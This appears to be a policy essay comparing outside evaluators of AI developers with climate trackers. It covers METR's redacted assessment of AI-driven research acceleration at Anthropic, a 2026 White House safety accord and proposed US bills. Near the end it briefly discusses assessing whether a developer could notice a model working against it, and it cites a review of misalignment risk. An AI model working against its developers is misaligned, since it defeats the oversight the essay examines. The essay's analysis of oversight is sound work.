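Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

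The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. If a law had limited the pace to 1.5 times the historical rate, the analyst's choices could have determined whether Anthropic was over the limit.

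UNEP's margin of error for global emissions is only about 9%, but comparing it with METR's is a little unfair to METR, which estimated a rate of change. That is harder to estimate than a level, such as UNEP's emissions total. Even UNEP could not tell whether emissions rose or fell in 2025.

Access to unreleased models changed what METR could see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone could also be explained by one model being a large step forward while the pace otherwise stayed the same. The results for unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

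But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. UNEP could refuse when the US government asked it to delete its data on the United States, but METR had agreed to Anthropic's terms in advance and could only disclose that the evidence had been removed.

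Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and a faster race would itself be a safety problem. But the details are also worth a lot of money to a competitor, so the company would have wanted to keep them secret anyway. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

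Outsiders can't tell which redactions were needed for safety. METR could, because its staff saw the originals, so developers could let the evaluator publish an opinion on each redaction. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, but he also wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

METR had other reasons to be cautious. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The CAT's analysts, by contrast, can keep working without any country's permission.

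### What the August report left out

METR also used its access to check a claim Anthropic had made. In the public version of the August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than two times. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

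The public sentence was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that describing the figure as roughly two would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not stating its official position, concluded from the later assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

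Raters who work only from published documents, as SaferAI does, could not have found this. SaferAI would have given the company credit for having a threshold, and FLI's panel would have seen only the reassuring sentence. Climate trackers rarely face this problem. When India set a target it was already on course to beat, the CAT could show this from India's energy data.

In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. A rater who compared only the two verdicts would have missed this disagreement. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

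The terms of access have improved since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, though it made no redactions. Under the newer terms, METR may always disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Companies still grant such terms voluntarily, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, who argues that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

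### Auditors before standards

Climate trackers have official counterparts. The UN secretariat keeps a public registry of pledges and adds them up, and the IPCC supplies science that governments have approved. AI developers publish frameworks in their own formats, and no public body combines them into an assessment of the whole industry. METR comes closest with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR is a nonprofit, and the companies took part voluntarily.

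The US government has started to ask for outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised internal control standards by the end of January, along with independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord.

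The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they might audit against are due. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the companies and the government have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should cover. Financial auditors apply the same accounting rules to every client, but an AI auditor may have to use whatever standard the client has written. If that standard is weak, even a strict audit would produce a good report. The Paris Agreement's technical reviews have the same flaw, because the experts take a country's target as given.

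### What new laws would change

The accord is not binding and carries no penalties. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would go further. The table compares the bills with Anthropic's draft, based on Bot Mutiny's account of the draft and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government could do | Stronger state laws |
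|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block models | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
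| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators who register but need no licence | Block a model only if it poses an imminent risk above the harm threshold | Some would lose force |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve access. Government evaluators would have a legal right of access, so they would not have to accept a company's redactions in exchange for it, and the company could not change its mind and stop a check partway through. The public might still see little, since officials also keep commercial secrets, but evaluators other than METR would have seen the evidence and could say whether METR had interpreted it correctly. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills but see its timing as the biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months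 as it would have made in about three years at its old pace.

Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors need a licence and answer to a regulator. Without licensing, the main check on a lenient AI evaluator would be its reputation, and the developers who choose the evaluator may prefer a lenient one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic says its proposals are sensible policies that it has advocated openly since June.

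Laws already in force require less. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire any. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, also imposes no general duty of outside audit, though it lets the European Commission evaluate the most powerful models or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further and commits signatories to outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

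Judges and negotiators have used the climate trackers' findings, but no institution can stop a country from emitting. If Congress passed any of these bills, an evaluator's finding about an AI model could lead the government to block it within weeks. AI evaluators could then have much more power than the climate trackers, even though the evaluators' measurements are less reliable. That is a good reason to require evaluators to be competent and independent before their findings have legal effect.

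### Where the comparison breaks down

Raters of AI developers have an easier job in some ways because there are few leading developers. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, a team of seven or eight could assess all six companies in the accord twice a year. The CAT could not afford to send analysts into the energy ministries of nearly 200 countries for eleven weeks each. Raters of AI developers lack permission for such access, but a law could grant it at fairly little cost.

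The speed of AI development makes the raters' work harder. A climate pledge usually covers five or ten years, so an assessment that is a few months old is still useful. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, in that time it would have made progress that used to take more than seven months. Companies also change their frameworks at short notice, while a government that weakens its pledge has to do so in a public registry.

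The largest difference is that warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, while a single developer could cause an AI catastrophe. A small country that breaks its climate promise does little damage, and a large emitter can partly make up for others. But suppose five AI companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a sixth has a 5% chance. If their failures are independent, the combined chance is about 5.5%. Halving the risk at all five careful companies would lower the combined chance only to 5.2%, while halving it at the careless one would lower it to 3.0%.

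A government would therefore learn very little from an industry average, and raters have less need than climate trackers for a unit that can be summed. They can instead ask whether each developer could prevent the theft of a dangerous model or notice a model working against it. The answers matter most for the developer with the weakest safeguards, which also has the least reason to give outsiders access. Of the four companies that did not answer FLI's 2026 survey, only xAI is covered by the White House accord, through its owner SpaceX.
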